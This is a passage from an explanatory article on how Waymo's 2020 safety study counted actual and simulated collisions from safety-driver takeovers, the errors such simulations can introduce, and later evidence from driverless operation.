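The cars also had 20 actual contacts. In two of these, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

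| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, with an airbag | 3 | 5 |

Leaving out the simulated contacts would have removed 13 of the 17 more serious contacts, including the worst. The remaining data would have shown mostly rear-end collisions, which made up 14 of the 18 actual contacts. Only one actual contact was an angled collision, the kind typical of junctions, and the simulations added 14 more of these.

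The choice also affects comparisons with human drivers. *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a commentary on the paper, notes that 62% of the events never happened. It estimates that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 events over the same distance, most of them minor. Waymo's 20 actual contacts are far below that range, but the full total of 47 falls within it. The commentary still concludes that Waymo is much safer, on the grounds that none of the events were Waymo's fault.

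### Errors in the simulated outcomes

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can underestimate or overestimate collisions. Their models give a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. If a following driver has to react within 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision, and 80% of drivers would, a model with one typical reaction time predicts no collisions in 100 such takeovers, although we would expect about 20. If only 40% of drivers would react in time, the model predicts 100 collisions instead of about 60. As a possible improvement, they suggest assigning each takeover a probability of collision, which would avoid this error.

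They also had to judge how particular drivers would behave. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. An alert driver might have swerved, but they assumed that this one was impaired or very tired and would not react. The simulation therefore ended with the car hitting the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 miles per hour.

Other driving studies show that such assumptions can change how many collisions occur. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a fixed path, which can produce collisions that a real driver would avoid. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) copied a simulated scene and made the leading car brake, but the standard model of the following driver kept such large gaps that no collisions occurred. The study then used a range of simulated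 drivers, from timid to aggressive.

Missed collisions could affect Waymo's total more than false ones. The simulations found 29 contacts, so at most 29 can be false, but they found no contact in about 27,000 or more other takeovers. If one in 1,000 of those would have ended in contact, the simulations missed about as many contacts as they found. The true error rate may be much lower, since most takeovers had nothing to do with safety.

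Learned simulators can have another bias, because safety drivers keep many collisions out of the training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate video of what will happen next on the road. The researchers gave them scenes from 100 real accidents, half a second before impact. Two existing models predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of scenes. The simulated car often did not follow the specified path, for example by stopping. A model trained partly on accident videos predicted 86% of the collisions and gave false alarms in 8% of similar safe clips.

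A takeover simulated with either of the first two models would usually have ended safely, even just before a crash. Waymo's 2020 driver models used data from real collisions and near-collisions, which should reduce this bias.

The 2020 simulations also stopped at the first impact, because vehicle motion after a crash is hard to model. Schwall and colleagues note that no later impact is more severe than the first in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in similar areas, and in 95% of fatal ones. Stopping at the first impact therefore loses little information about severity, although it leaves later impacts uncounted.

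### Later evidence and current practice

Driverless operation lets Waymo observe outcomes that a safety driver would previously have cut short. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) records 20 contacts and no reported injuries in the first million miles without an operator on board. The 2020 data show 7.7 contacts per million miles, including simulated ones. Because the software had changed and Waymo had expanded into California, this difference does not establish whether the simulations missed some contacts.

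A more direct check would use recordings of close calls from driverless vehicles. Researchers could hide the last few seconds of each recording, simulate them from the same starting point and compare the result with what happened. This would measure missed and false collisions, at least for situations like those in the recordings.

Waymo still combines observed and simulated collisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a new version of the system. One compares the version's predicted collision rate at each severity level with an adjusted human benchmark. Another covers improper stops and stranded vehicles, including their contribution to collisions, because a car that stops in traffic can also be a hazard. Waymo then checks its predictions against data collected after deployment.

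*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* uses only crashes observed over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries or deployed airbags than the human benchmarks. This is strong evidence about the cars' safety, but it does not show whether the simulations predicted individual outcomes correctly.

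Waymo also uses models of human drivers to judge whether a person could have avoided a crash. Waymo (2026) introduced a new model, developed with TU Delft, to represent a careful and competent driver. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that outsiders should assume Waymo presents the most favourable story it can about a crash and give it no credit beyond what it claims. The models of other road users in the 2020 study were proprietary, so outside researchers could not rerun the takeovers with slower or less attentive drivers to see how many more contacts would result.
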